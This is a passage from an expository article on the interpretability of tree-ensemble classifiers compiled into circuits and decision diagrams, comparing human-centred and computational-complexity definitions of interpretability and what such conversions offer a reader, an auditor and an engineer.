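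| Diagram for the phoneme forest | 1,410,646 nodes |

The units differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The twonorm circuits are compact for converted classifiers, but even a much smaller circuit of this kind would be hard for a person to follow. A sorting network counts the votes for each class by passing 15 votes and one fixed "no" through ten layers of comparators. Anyone following it gate by gate must track up to 16 values after every layer. Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory.

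A longer list of rules can be easier to work with, because a reader can check one rule at a time, forget it if it fails, and stop at the first one that holds. Some participants in Booth and colleagues' study mentioned this advantage of DNF. It disappears when the classifier rejects the input, because the reader then has to check every rule.

The sorting network also becomes easy to understand once somebody explains its purpose. "At least 8 of the 15 trees vote yes" replaces up to 126 gates per class, and anyone can check it by counting the votes. Similarly, "an odd number of features hold" replaces the 111 gates that compute parity for 20 features.

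This may not conflict with the finding that named concepts slow people down, because the concepts in that experiment were new to the participants, who had to look up each definition. Most people already know how to count votes. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which recognising intermediate concepts sometimes helped people predict a program's output faster. A name such as "gate 412" would probably not help anyone. Conversion software should therefore keep labels such as "tree 7 votes yes" and "votes for class 1", even though they add nothing to the logic.

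Size can still rule expressions out. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, because people can read and remember only so much, but not as sufficient. By that standard, a million-node diagram is too large to be interpretable, whatever its labels are.

### Easy to compute or easy to understand

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proposed a definition of interpretability based on computational complexity rather than on human readers. Bassan and colleagues use it to compare ensembles with single models. They call a type of model interpretable in this sense if software can efficiently generate explanations for its decisions. Each comparison is for a particular question, such as whether certain feature values guarantee a decision. Decision trees are strictly more interpretable than tree ensembles for a question if it belongs to some complexity class for trees but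 is hard for a strictly larger class for ensembles.

The best argument for this definition is that looking at a model can mislead people about the reasons for its decisions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have paths with many unnecessary conditions. It reports such paths in textbook examples and in trees from many different learning algorithms. A doctor who reads such a path may concentrate on symptoms that made no difference. Software can quickly remove the unnecessary conditions, so the doctor is helped by an explanation that is easy to compute rather than by seeing the tree. The definition also permits proofs, and its results don't depend on who took part in an experiment.

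An explanation also has to inform somebody. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that people's behaviour, not the model builder's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. This standard and the computational one can give different results. Booth and colleagues found that forms that make questions easier for software neither helped nor hindered people overall. The sonar forest's sufficient reasons are quick to compute but contain 36 measurements on average. Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows across a family of models. Tree ensembles are a hard family, yet most people could follow a forest of three trees with two tests each.

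The human definition is closer to what most people mean by the word, so a proof that explanations can be computed in polynomial time would be better described as showing that they are "easy to compute". That is still worth proving, because software has to find an explanation before anyone can read it.

### One forest, three users

The ring forest has 25 trees, 615 nodes, 20 numeric inputs and two classes. Ji and Darwiche took 0.02 seconds to convert it into circuits with a total of 641 nodes. The value of the conversion depends on who needs the result.

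**A person who wants to read the model** gains nothing from the circuits. They are slightly larger than the forest and harder to follow, because a reader can take the forest one tree at a time, following at most four tests to reach each tree's vote. The ordered diagram, with 190,706 nodes, is even less suitable. A short formula trained directly on the data would be better for this reader, if its accuracy is acceptable. Someone who only wants to understand one decision needs a list of the smallest changes to the input that would reverse it.

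**An auditor with many questions about individual decisions** is well served, but by a different circuit. The restricted version has about 206,000 nodes per class and took nine minutes to build. Once it exists, software can use it to find the complete reason for any decision, and from that the number of features that must change to reverse it. The procedure works upwards through the complete reason:

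- Making a single condition false takes one change.
- An AND fails as soon as either side fails, so it takes the smaller of the two numbers.
- An OR fails only if both sides fail, so the numbers add up. This works because the two sides share no features.

For Susan, the patient from an earlier section, the complete reason is "age is 55 or over, and blood type is A or weight is over". Making the OR false takes two changes and making the age condition false takes one, so the fewest changes needed is one. The auditor never has to read the 206,000 nodes. If the auditor has only a few questions, the nine minutes would probably be wasted, since a solver can usually answer each one directly from an encoding of the forest.

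An engineer can use the 641-node circuits to try to prove a property of the classifier, such as that raising a certain measurement never turns a yes into a no. Adding an auxiliary variable for each gate converts the circuits into a CNF of roughly 2,000 clauses, which is small for a SAT solver, although a small encoding doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The circuits are convenient but not essential, because the engineer could also encode the trees and their votes directly.

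Ties could make the proof fail for the deployed program, because Ji and Darwiche's circuits accept a tied input for both classes, while the program has to choose one. With 25 trees and two classes there are no ties, so the proof also holds for the program as long as the circuits and the program apply the thresholds in the same way.
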